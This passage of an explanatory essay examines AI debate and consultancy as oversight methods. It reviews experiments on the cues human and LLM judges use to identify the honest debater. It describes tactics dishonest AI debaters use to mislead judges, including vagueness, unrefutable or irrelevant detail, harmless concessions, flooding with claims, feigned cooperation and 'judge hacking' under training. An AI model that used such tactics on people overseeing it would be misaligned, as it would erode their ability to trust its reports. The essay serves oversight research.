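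But this reasoning applies only to details that the story could contradict. Suppose that the debater arguing for the bribe is choosing among three claims:

| Claim | Could a quote refute it? | Probability of a bribe if the claim stands | Probability of a bribe if the opponent refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oren had reasons to stay on good terms with the company. | No, it fits both answers | 50% | Does not apply |
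| Oren had already turned back when the gear light failed. | Yes | 83% | 6% |
| Oren decided to take the bribe as the agent counted out the third bill. | No, the story never describes his thoughts | 50% | Does not apply |

The percentages are for a judge who starts at 50% and assumes that the debater would make each claim whether or not it was true. They also depend on two invented figures. If there was a bribe, the second claim survives the opponent's reply 95% of the time. If there was none, the opponent finds the passage about the gear light 80% of the time, so the claim survives 20% of the time. The odds are therefore 95 to 20 in favor of a bribe if the claim survives, and 80 to 5 against a bribe if the opponent refutes it.

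No quote from the story would refute the first or third claim, whichever answer was right, so neither should move the judge. But the third is the most vivid, and a judge who has not read the story may not notice that it differs from the second. If the judge gave it as much weight as the second, the dishonest debater would raise the probability of a bribe from 50% to 83% without any evidence. The honest debater can object that nothing in the story supports the claim, but that objection is weaker than a quote that contradicts it.

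### Debates about floating ice

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how human debaters avoided commitment in debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The debaters argued over questions from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Their early free-text debates did not work reliably, even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

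The dishonest debater could often ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or object that it was not precise enough to answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant, then added a new question to gain control of the discussion. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections a debater had answered. Vagueness often helped the dishonest debater in these debates, though it should have counted against them.

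Barnes and colleagues then tried a stricter format, in which the debaters repeatedly narrowed their dispute to one part of the argument and the judge decided the last round. Each argument could have only 250 characters, which left room for ambiguous words. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this does not make the water spill over. If it includes the air, the displacement does not change. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could choose the meaning that made that step true. The opponent could not reliably explain this trick to a judge in so little space.

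Barnes and colleagues point out that honest debaters inevitably make ambiguous statements too, so a judge could not just vote against the more ambiguous debater. Their solution was *cross-examination*, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it cannot adapt its answer to it.

One example is a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 10. There are four (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". Under cross-examination, the debater has to specify whether the second range includes 5. If it doesn't, 7 is the only prime in it. If it does, the debater has counted 5 twice. If the debater gives different answers at different times, the honest side can show the judge the inconsistency.

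Cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples. The rule relies on copies of the debaters, which people cannot make of themselves, so the researchers approximated it by asking debaters to act in good faith and replay the debate from an earlier point when an answer had changed.

They also told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a debater caught lying or misleading should lose. Under this rule, a judge can decide a debate on a single refuted detail, without weighing two long arguments against each other. The rule would be risky in debates like those of Michael and colleagues, where honest debaters sometimes said false things too.

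A dishonest debater who commits to details is also less likely to be exposed when the opponent cannot tell which details are wrong. Barnes once argued both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was fairly sure that the dishonest argument was wrong, but could not find the flaw. A long argument with a few hidden errors can survive even a format that narrows the dispute. If the honest debater has to guess which half of the argument to challenge, each guess removes about half of the remaining errors from the dispute. Eight errors would fall to about one after three guesses and to an average of one eighth after six (calculated here), so the final round would probably concern a true claim.

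### Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi

Psychologists have studied whether irrelevant details make a witness more believable. Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, had participants read court cases with conflicting witnesses. In a civil case about a car that hit a pedestrian, how detailed one side's account was compared with the other's affected how credible each witness seemed and how much of the negligence participants assigned to each party. In a criminal case about a robbery and murder, the amount of detail in the prosecution witness's testimony affected judgments of guilt. Some participants reasoned that a witness who gave more details remembered both the trivial details and the culprit better.

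Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a second pair of experiments, which he and Loftus published in 1989. In one, college students read a short summary of a criminal case. The prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit, and the defense witness said it was someone else. Depending on the version, the defense witness remembered the culprit dropping either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". In some versions, a lawyer also asked the prosecution witness what the items were, and she could not remember.

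When the opposing witness could not remember the items, 47% of the students who read the vague defense testimony found the defendant guilty, compared with 6% of those who read about the Milk Duds. When nobody asked her about the items, the extra detail had no statistically significant effect. The students therefore seem to have used the details to compare the witnesses' memories, rather than treating detail itself as a sign of truth.

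In the experiment, the opposing witness made the trivial detail more persuasive, but debate is supposed to work because opponents make weak arguments less persuasive. A dishonest debater might mention that the agent who paid Oren wore a green scarf, then accuse the honest debater of not knowing the story well enough to discuss it. The honest debater could answer that the scarf has nothing to do with why Oren turned back. The witness in the experiment had no chance to respond, so a debate judge may be harder to mislead this way than the students were.

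The effect does not appear in every study. Bell reports that he and Jones found no significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty in four studies in 1994. He also cites Wells and Leippe (1981), who found that people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately. A juror who trusted the witness with more accurate trivial details would then tend to trust the wrong one.

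Trivial details are even weaker evidence of knowledge in AI debates, because both debaters have read the story and can mention the scarf whichever answer they defend. The validity of such details is therefore probably close to 50%, though no one has measured it in the experiments described here.

### Details that someone could check

Some details are harder for a liar to provide than the color of a scarf. The *verifiability approach*, a method of lie detection, assumes that liars need details to sound convincing, but that an investigator could use those details to expose them. Liars can avoid this risk by offering details that no one can check, such as dropping their last cigarette when a rabbit startled them in the park. The investigator therefore counts only details that someone could check, such as a credit card purchase or a conversation with a named person.

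Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *The verifiability approach*, collected written statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not. They told half of the participants beforehand that an investigator would look for verifiable details. This warning led truth tellers to provide more verifiable details but had no such effect on liars, so the two groups became easier to tell apart.

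In this experiment, the mock criminals stole an exam, while the others went about their usual business on campus. Both groups then claimed to have done nothing unusual. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, repeated the version that included the warning, with 72 participants. They did so partly because every earlier study in a recent review had been co-written by at least one of the method's three inventors. Truth tellers again gave more verifiable details, but the difference was much smaller.

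| | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable details per truthful statement | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| Verifiable details per deceptive statement | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Chance that a truth teller gives more verifiable details than a liar | 79% | 64% |
| Chance that a truth teller gives more details of any kind | 86% | 71% |

The first three percentages and the last follow from the published effect sizes if the counts form a bell curve, which is only roughly true. They show how valid each cue is. In both experiments, the total number of details was a better sign of honesty than the number of verifiable ones. Liars in the replication gave fewer unverifiable details than truth tellers (13.8 compared with 17.6), although Verschuere and colleagues had predicted they would give more. The researchers therefore question whether the two kinds of detail are worth distinguishing.

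The results may understate the benefit of checking, because only 46% of participants in the replication thought anyone was likely to check their details. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to check.

The liar in the experiment had been stealing an exam and so had few checkable details to report about the innocent activities in the false alibi. A dishonest AI debater, however, can take as many accurate, checkable details from the story as the word limit allows. If researchers warned debaters that judges would look for such details, both sides could add more.

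The only details dishonest debaters would struggle to find are those that support the wrong answer on the disputed point. A guide for interviewers from CREST, a British research center on security threats, makes a similar distinction. If someone claims that a certain person attended an event, proof that the person exists does not confirm the account, so the investigator has to find out whether the person was there. Likewise, a judge in the debate about Oren learns little from a quote proving that the agent exists, or even that he handed over money. The useful details are about what the money was for, because those would differ between a bribe and wages.

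### More claims, lower accuracy

Language models can produce details much faster than a human witness can. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a given position. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing people's agreement with that position, on a scale from 0 to 100, with a control group's.

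Researchers gave the models eight prompts, including ones for storytelling and moral appeals. The most persuasive prompt asked for facts and evidence. It changed people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a prompt that simply asked the model to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured *information density*, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.76, though the 95% interval was very wide (0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. Across all experimental conditions, information density accounted for an estimated 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were.

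The additional claims were less reliable. Fact-checking found 78% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o accurate under the other prompts, but 62% under the prompt for facts and evidence. GPT-4.5 also became less accurate under this prompt in both studies that tested it.

False claims do not seem to have been especially persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. They also found no evidence that, for a given number of claims, a higher share of false ones made the models more persuasive. The models may have produced more false claims because they produced more claims overall, and the participants had no easy way to tell which were false.

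These experiments had no opposing debater, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate, and the models' responses had no length limit. The experiments also measured changes in political opinions, which often have no right answer, so they do not show how often detail would lead a debate judge to the wrong verdict.

A word limit may reduce the advantage. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well newer AI models and elite competitive debaters persuaded people in separate text conversations. The AI was more persuasive by 4.6 points and averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as people do, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. This restriction reduced both the number of words and the number of claims, so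 the experiment cannot separate the effect of detail from that of length. Khan and colleagues limited their debaters to 150 words per argument, about half the length of the AI's unrestricted replies.

The same debaters made 54% more checkable claims after practice than before, but were not significantly more persuasive. This is consistent with the earlier results, because the increase was only about 1.6 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would add about half a point (calculated here), which is too little for the experiment to detect.

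An opponent could make large numbers of claims riskier. In the conditions that the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues identified as most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. This works out to about seven false claims instead of one. If an opponent has a 20% chance of refuting each false claim, independently of the others, the chance of refuting at least one is

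1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ

where n is the number of false claims. It rises from 20% for one false claim to 79% for seven (calculated here from an invented detection rate). The rate would probably fall in a real debate, because an opponent with 150 words has little room to check and answer 22 claims.

Even a successful refutation would help only if the judge gave it enough weight. Barnes and colleagues gave their judges a rule that one proven lie should decide the debate. But a judge impressed by the number of details would still have 21 other unrefuted claims.

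## Concession, tone and responsiveness to the judge

Quotes, length, confidence and detail all make a debater's case look stronger, but a concession gives up part of the case. A judge might take it as a sign of candor, because a debater with good evidence can concede a weak point and still win, or as a sign of defeat. The right reading depends on what the debater concedes and why.

### Giving up a point and giving up the answer

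In the debate about Oren, the dishonest debater relies on the fact that he left a meeting with a company agent carrying a full wallet. The honest debater could concede this in different ways:

| Reply | What the debater gives up |
|---|---|
| "Oren did take the agent's money, but it was six weeks' flying pay." | A fact, with an explanation that makes it harmless |
| "Oren did take the agent's money." | A fact that the opponent can go on using |
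| "Oren took the money, and the story does suggest a bribe." | The answer |

The honest debater loses very little by explaining the money as flying pay, because the opponent could have proved the payment with a quote anyway. If the debater admits the payment without explaining it, the judge is left to wonder what it was for. If the debater admits that the story suggests a bribe, the judge can reasonably rule against them.

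Suppose that every good point doubles the odds for the debater who makes it. If the honest debater has four points and the dishonest debater has two, the odds are 4 to 1 for the honest debater, who can concede a point and still lead 2 to 1. With only three points, the same concession would leave the debate even. Conceding a point may therefore suggest that a debater has points to spare. But a dishonest debater with well-chosen quotes can also be ahead, and language models tend to expect to win whichever side they are on.

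A dishonest debater can also concede a point that doesn't weaken its case. It might admit that Oren was a skilled pilot, or that the story never gives the agent's name. Both admissions make the debater seem fair-minded, but neither makes it more likely that the money was wages. A judge can test a concession by asking whether it helps the opponent's case.

Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues reported how often each side conceded minor points, so the validity of this cue is unknown. The available evidence is about debaters that conceded the answer itself.

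### Models that conceded when they were wrong

Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer. In those transcripts, a concession was strong evidence that a debater was the dishonest one. The researchers attribute the concessions to the models' training on human ratings, which encourages honesty to some degree. On exam questions, a model might introduce a subtle error to reach its assigned answer and then point it out.

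These concessions help the judge, but they also make debate look more effective than it is. If the dishonest debater concedes in a share c of debates, and the judge is always right in those and has an accuracy of a in the others, then

overall accuracy = c + (1 − c) · a

If a debater conceded in 20% of debates and the judge was right in 75% of the rest, the judge would be right 80% of the time overall. Khan and colleagues point out that if a model conceded every time it was wrong, judges would reach 100% accuracy. This would not help on a question the model itself did not know the answer to, because it would have no reason to concede.

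Khan and colleagues therefore tried to stop their models from conceding, and choosing the most tempting wrong answers helped. They had to revise the prompts many times, and one small change to the wording of the consultant's prompt led the consultant to concede on an additional 3% of the questions. They gave both debaters nearly the same prompt, partly because a model was more likely to concede if the prompt revealed that its answer was wrong.

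Concessions became more common when a second model criticized the debater's drafts. The critic sometimes suggested improvements that a dishonest debater could not make, such as better evidence for a claim that the story did not support. Khan and colleagues responded by repeating the assigned answer in the request for a revision, telling the debater not to concede, and letting it ignore suggestions that would weaken its argument. They also told the critic to suggest arguments that did not need quotes when the story contained no supporting ones.

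The criticism also created an unintended cue. Dishonest debaters were more likely than honest ones to mention in their arguments that they had received a critique, so a judge who noticed this could have used it to identify the dishonest side without considering the evidence. Khan and colleagues removed the cue by rejecting any argument that contained the word "critique".

### Why other debaters might not concede

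Debaters are less likely to concede when they have more to lose by conceding. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a debater's score was log₂(p), where p was the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. A dishonest debater who kept arguing and ended at 20% would score −2.3, while one who conceded and fell to 1% would score −6.6 (calculated here). Michael and colleagues did not penalize long debates, because they did not want to give debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose faster. They still thought their dishonest debaters might have given up too easily.

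The way experimenters choose arguments can also remove concessions. In the main experiment by Khan and colleagues, a model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts. If each draft independently had an 80% chance of conceding, and the model always picked a draft without a concession when there was one, the chosen argument would concede only 2.8% of the time (0.8¹⁶). Real drafts by the same model would resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher, but a judge who saw only the chosen arguments would still underestimate how inclined the debater was to concede.

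Experimenters can also forbid concessions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) told every debater not to concede or abandon its position. If debaters obey such a rule, the judge learns nothing from their refusal to concede.

Honest debaters may concede as well. A model that concedes whenever it cannot find convincing evidence would sometimes give up the correct answer, especially on questions where quotes can't easily support it. Its concession is a sign of missing evidence, which often but not always means that the answer is wrong.

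The formula for the validity of confidence also works for concessions. Suppose, to use invented figures, that dishonest debaters concede in 20% of debates and honest ones in 2%, independently of each other. If only one debater concedes, that debater is the honest one just 8% of the time, so the judge should vote for the opponent. If dishonest debaters learn to concede as rarely as honest ones, that figure rises to 50% and the cue no longer helps the judge.

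### Admitting a point and refuting it

Persuasion researchers call a message *two-sided* if it mentions arguments against its own conclusion. O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis found that mentioning these arguments makes a message more persuasive if the speaker also refutes them, but not if the speaker leaves them unanswered.

This gives the honest debater in the story about Oren a reason to mention the money and explain it. However, the dishonest debater can do the same with the failed gear light: "Oren did turn back only after the light failed, but he had been waiting for an excuse." This admits the honest side's best evidence and offers an explanation that quotes may be unable to refute. Because either side can acknowledge the evidence against it, a judge who is impressed by that alone is responding to a cue rather than to the content of the explanation.

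The research on two-sided messages mostly applies to a speaker who addresses an audience alone, as in consultancy. A dishonest consultant can raise a weak objection, refute it and leave out the strong one, and the judge may then believe that they have heard both sides. In a debate, the opponent can raise the strong objection, so this tactic is less effective. Mentioning an opposing point may also help a debater less, because the judge would probably have heard it anyway.

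### Advice from judges who were also debaters

The participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment discussed tone and cooperation at their feedback meetings, mostly in connection with consultancies. They warned judges not to believe an expert "just because they engage with you as a judge". They told dishonest consultants that acting compliant can be useful, especially when the judge becomes suspicious. A suspicious judge might wonder, for example, why the question would offer the other answer if nothing in the story supported it.

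Both judges and debaters were also advised to hide their frustration, be as cooperative as possible and respond even to unimportant questions.

The advice shows why courtesy is a poor guide to honesty. The same 19 people served as experts and judges, so the consultants knew what judges liked, and the judges knew that a dishonest consultant had reason to be polite. An honest consultant had the same reason, so if everyone followed the advice, courtesy would have a validity of about 50%. Courtesy is also easier to copy than a good quote, because a consultant needs no evidence to thank the judge for a question and answer it patiently.

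Rudeness is not much more informative. A consultant may get frustrated because the judge has found a contradiction in a dishonest argument or because the judge does not believe an honest one. A judge who treats frustration as a sign of lying will sometimes punish an honest consultant for the judge's own mistake.

The advice came from discussion, and Michael and colleagues did not measure how polite or cooperative the experts were. Their error tags show that judges sometimes relied on superficial behaviors, but don't identify which ones. It is therefore unclear how many verdicts courtesy influenced before the participants warned each other about it.

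Participants also suggested ways for judges to get more out of a consultant's cooperation. A judge could tell the consultant why the other answer might be right. Honest and dishonest consultants both tried harder to disprove this argument, which gave the judge more chances to catch a lie. A judge could also ask for specific lines of the story, even random ones from a part the consultant had not mentioned, and have the consultant explain them. A dishonest consultant can easily give a friendly answer to a general question, but may contradict itself when explaining a passage it did not choose.

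### Does answering the judge's questions help?

Khan and colleagues compared debates in which the judge could comment and ask questions after each round with debates in which the judge only read the finished transcript. Human judges were equally accurate in both, which surprised Khan and colleagues because questions let judges direct the debate toward whatever they were most unsure about.

An honest debater can lose by ignoring the judge, which contributed to about three (5%) of the debates that human judges got wrong. But judges cannot rely on the honest side to be more responsive, since the dishonest debater can also answer them. If both answer, the judge gets more argument from each side and may be no closer to the truth.

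LLM judges did not benefit from interactive debates either, and their accuracy declined somewhat. GPT-4-Turbo both asked the questions and played the experts in these debates.

In consultancies, by contrast, LLM judges became more accurate as the number of rounds increased, and both honest and dishonest consultants became less persuasive. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking questions made the judge less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to accept whatever the consultant claimed. If judges had given credit for every answer, consultants should have become more persuasive with each round. The judge's skepticism may have improved accuracy as much as anything the consultants said.

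### When an expert agrees with the judge

An expert can also appeal to a judge by defending what the judge already believes. We can learn little about this from the QuALITY experiments, because their judges started without strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers COVID-19, a topic on which people did have strong opinions. Its judges, 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, decided whether specific scientific claims were true.

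The 121 claims were hard to judge even for people with accurate general views. Someone who rightly believes that masks protect against the disease might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Rahman and colleagues also screened the claims for wording that could give away which were true.

GPT-4o played all the experts and received relevant sources to cite. Each debate or consultancy lasted three rounds, and participants could ask questions. Debate raised participants' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among people with mainstream views, the final difference between debate and consultancy was about 15 percentage points. Among skeptics it was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

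In consultancy, Rahman and colleagues assigned the consultant's position without regard to what the participant believed. Their results show how participants responded when the consultant agreed or disagreed with them:

| Participant's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (agrees) | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | Wrong (agrees) | 90 | 19% |
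| Wrong | Right (disagrees) | 83 | 75% |
| Right | Wrong (disagrees) | 140 | 49% |

Participants rarely changed their minds when the consultant agreed with them, whether they were right or wrong. When a wrong consultant disagreed with participants who had the correct answer, about half of them gave it up. Overall, participants ended up on the consultant's side in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 63% when it was wrong (calculated here), so they could distinguish good advice from bad only to some extent.

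The table also shows that consultants who agreed with the participant were right in 135 of 225 sessions, or 60%. This is the rate at which the participants' own first answers were right in those sessions. When experimenters assign positions at random, an expert's agreement gives judges no new information about whether they are right, although it may make them feel more certain.

Style could not help participants much either. The same model argued for true and false claims, with the same instructions to cite sources, so right and wrong consultants probably sounded much alike. Adding an opponent made it harder to mislead people. Participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. The experiment did not vary style separately from evidence, so it does not show how much of the consultants' influence came from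 sounding authoritative.

Rahman and colleagues also tested LLM judges, some of which had personas with human backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. The judges with personas reached 78.5% accuracy in debate, compared with 69.8% for those without, so prior beliefs do not necessarily make an LLM judge less accurate. They repeated the LLM experiment with claims about climate change, but their results for human judges cover only COVID-19.

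### Models that argue against their own views

If experts can choose which answer to defend, they may choose the one the judge prefers. Carro and colleagues tested this with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected 300 questions without a verifiable answer, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each model for its view several times, in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model was consistent with itself.

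Before a debate or consultancy, a model chose a side after reading a description of a judge who was likely to disagree with it. It switched to the judge's presumed side far more often than when it had no information about the judge. A judge who reveals an opinion may therefore attract experts who agree with it. Experimenters can prevent this by assigning the answers, as in the debates about stories, but a debater can still phrase its assigned answer to suit the judge.

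Carro and colleagues then had every pair of models debate the questions, with each model arguing both sides. The debates had three rounds, with speeches of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged them. Despite the descriptions the debaters had read, the judge was told to be objective and not to play a character. All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for their own view than against it.

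Carro and colleagues think this supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge may simply have shared the debaters' views. It judged each question 24 times and chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters changed. The four debaters also tended to resolve moral conflicts in similar ways, for example by obeying the law even if this meant breaking a promise. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had the same priorities, a model that argued for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's view too, and could have won more often without making better arguments.

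GPT-5-chat also compared pairs of arguments that a single model had written for opposite sides of a question. GPT-5-chat did not know which side the model believed. It tended to rate the argument against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Models also attacked their opponents slightly more when they argued against their own view. In one set of comparisons, GPT-5-chat found the argument for the model's own view less aggressive in 54% of the pairs.

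An opinion GPT-5-chat shares with the models is unlikely to explain its quality ratings, because it would then have favored the arguments the models believed. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, though they doubt that this applies to AI systems. The side a model rejects may also be harder to defend, so the model may have to give more examples and answer more objections.

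Whatever the cause, a judge who voted for the clearer and better documented argument would tend to favor the side the debater did not believe, which is a reason not to treat polish as a sign of sincerity. The result does not measure how well polish indicates the truth, because the questions had no established answers and a model can sincerely believe something false.

The same study found that judges may favor the debater who speaks last. In some debates, the second debater could read the first debater's latest speech before replying. In five of the six pairings, the second debater won far more than the roughly 145 of 290 debates expected if order made no difference. The second debater can appear more responsive because it has more to respond to, and no one can answer its final speech. If a coin toss decides who speaks second, this advantage has nothing to do with the truth. Khan and colleagues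 avoided it by having both debaters write at the same time.

### What LLM judges consider a good speech

People and LLM judges may not respond to style in the same way. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) compared them on 631 speeches about 76 controversial topics, such as whether to make more use of genetic engineering. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and automated methods produced the rest, some by combining arguments that people had written. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 on how well it worked as an opening speech for its side.

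Sternlicht and colleagues gave the same task to 23 language models. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. Many larger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B and the human raters both gave speeches by human experts an average of about 4. For speeches by GPT-2, a 2019 model, Qwen-72B's average was about 1.5, almost two points below the human raters' average.

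This severity did not extend to speeches by a more capable model. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches of about 600 words, and five of the best LLM judges all rated them higher than the speeches by human experts. Two of the judges were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B, so a preference among OpenAI's models for their own writing does not fully explain the result. No people rated the new speeches, so it is uncertain whether human judges would have agreed.

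In its explanations, Llama 3.3-70B praised the GPT-4.1 speeches most often for being coherent and clear. LLM judges do not always report what influenced them, but a capable model can write coherently and clearly for either side. If both debaters do so, their styles may differ too little to help a judge choose. If only one does, the judge probably learns more about the models' abilities than about their answers.

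The raters also judged how well a speech supported its assigned position, not whether the speech was right, and the topics had no agreed answer. A speech could deserve a 5 for defending a false claim well, so an LLM judge that agrees closely with people about good speeches may still be bad at finding the honest debater.

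## What happens to a cue once debaters are rewarded for winning

Most of the evidence on cues comes from debaters not trained to win debates, but Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train models. In their proposal, a model debates copies of itself (*self-play*), and training reinforces whatever wins. The model is therefore rewarded for using cues that judges favor, even if those cues are unrelated to the truth. Carro and colleagues call it *judge hacking* when AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases.

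### How a cue spreads

As a made-up example, suppose honest debaters sound certain in 80% of debates and dishonest ones in 40%. The judge likes certainty, so sounding certain adds ten percentage points to either side's chance of winning. The honest debater wins 83% of the time when it sounds certain and 73% when it doesn't. The dishonest debater wins 25% of the time when it sounds certain and 15% when it doesn't.

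If the next generation of debaters imitates only the arguments that won, the judge's bias toward arguments that sound certain will change the dishonest side much more than the honest side. Of the honest debaters' winning arguments, 82% sound certain, which is hardly more than before, and 53% of the dishonest debaters' winning arguments do. The honest debater usually wins whether or not it sounds certain, so most of its hesitant arguments are imitated too. The dishonest debater seldom wins, and sounding certain raises its chances by two thirds.

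The formula for the validity of confidence works for any cue that a debater either shows or doesn't show. Let p be the probability that the honest debater shows the cue and q the probability that the dishonest one does. In the example, one round of imitation lowers the cue's validity from 86% to 80%. The next table holds p at 80% and increases q as dishonest debaters learn to show the cue more often. All the values of p and q are invented. The last column is the accuracy of a judge who follows the cue when only one debater shows it and guesses otherwise, which is ½ + (p − q)/2.

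| Dishonest debaters who show the cue (q) | Debates in which only one side shows it | Validity | Accuracy from the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 86% | 70% |
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 23% | 17% | 43% |

A cue can also become useless without losing validity. If v is the validity, the formula can be written in terms of odds as

v / (1 − v) = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

so validity stays the same if training multiplies both sides' odds of showing the cue by the same number. If it multiplied them by ten, p would rise from 80% to 98% and q from 40% to 87%. The cue would still be right 86% of the time when only one debater showed it, but this would happen in only 15% of debates. A judge who had nothing else to go on would be right 55% of the time.

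A cue can quickly become common even without training. If 10% of a dishonest debater's drafts sound certain, and a selection model always favors those, the draft chosen from 16 will sound certain 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶, assuming the drafts are independent). Self-play can also spread a cue, because the same model argues both sides and a habit it picks up while defending right answers may carry over to debates in which it defends wrong ones.

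Dishonest debaters can even end up showing a cue more often than honest ones, as in the last row of the table. An attentive judge would eventually notice and stop rewarding the cue. But developers often keep an LLM judge unchanged during training, so it keeps rewarding the cue no matter how misleading it becomes.

### When copying costs too much

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published a model of the job market that explains when a signal stays informative even though everyone wants to send it. Employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Suppose one kind of worker is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker only ½, perhaps because studying comes more easily to them.

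If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a more productive worker whose education costs ½ per unit gains by studying, because 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 is more than 1. A less productive worker whose education costs 1 per unit would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than 1, and so does better without it. Employers can then tell who is productive by looking at education, even if it teaches nothing useful. If education cost both workers ½ per unit, both would get it and employers couldn't tell them apart.

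A debater who is rewarded for winning has a reason to show a cue if it raises their chance of winning overall. A cue can also lower that chance by taking up words that could have gone to evidence, or by giving the opponent something to refute. Suppose that a cue's effect on the judge adds ten percentage points to a debater's chance of winning. If these drawbacks subtract three points for the honest debater and fifteen for the dishonest one, only the honest debater has a reason to show the cue. If they subtract three points for both, both will show it.

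How hard a cue is to produce also has to depend on which answer the debater defends. In Spence's signaling model, studying is harder for some workers than for others. But when the same AI model argues both sides, the honest and dishonest debaters have the same abilities, so a cue that takes only skill will be equally hard for both.

The ranking below applies this test to six cues, starting with the one most likely to survive. It is an inference from the evidence on each cue, because none of these experiments measured how hard it is for each side to copy a cue.

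| Cue | Why copying may cost the dishonest debater more | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of quotes | It can't invent verified quotes, and the story may contain few that support the wrong answer | Long stories contain many passages that seem to |
| Specific detail | The opponent can refute invented details | Accurate but irrelevant details are safe |
| Concession | A real concession hurts a weak case more than a strong one | It can concede something harmless |
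| Confidence | An exposed error does more damage to a debater who sounded sure | No passage may contradict the claim |
| Tone and responsiveness | Hardly any reason | Either side can be polite and answer questions |
| Length | None | With less evidence to present, it gives up less by padding |

Quotes and details rank close together, and their order depends on the setting. Quotes rank higher here because the software checks every one, while a wrong detail is risky for a debater only if the opponent notices it.

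In debate, specific detail and confidence are harder to copy than politeness, mostly because of the opponent. Consultancy has no opponent, so these two cues should be about as easy to copy there as politeness. If this reasoning is right, rewarding experts for persuading the judge should do more harm in consultancy than in debate.

### Selecting for approval in debate and consultancy

Khan and colleagues tested this by selecting the most persuasive arguments. They made 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts a model wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. The model that picked the drafts had no access to the story, so, like the judge, it could not check them against the text.

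Each debater in the tournament received one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The more persuasive a debater was overall, the further its rating for correct answers exceeded its rating for incorrect ones, even though almost any improvement in persuasion could raise both. When Khan and colleagues had copies of the same model debate each other, judges were more accurate when the model was more persuasive.

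In consultancy, by contrast, the same kind of selection made the judge less accurate. As consultants chose from more drafts, those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending right ones.

Part of this decline may be due to the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. If a judge accepts honest consultants with probability a and dishonest ones with probability b, and both are equally common, then

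accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2 and the consultant's win rate = (a + b) / 2

A judge who agrees with consultants 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it accepts every honest consultant's answer. Consultants who learned only how to make the judge agree would push its accuracy toward 50%.

### Training a debater by self-play

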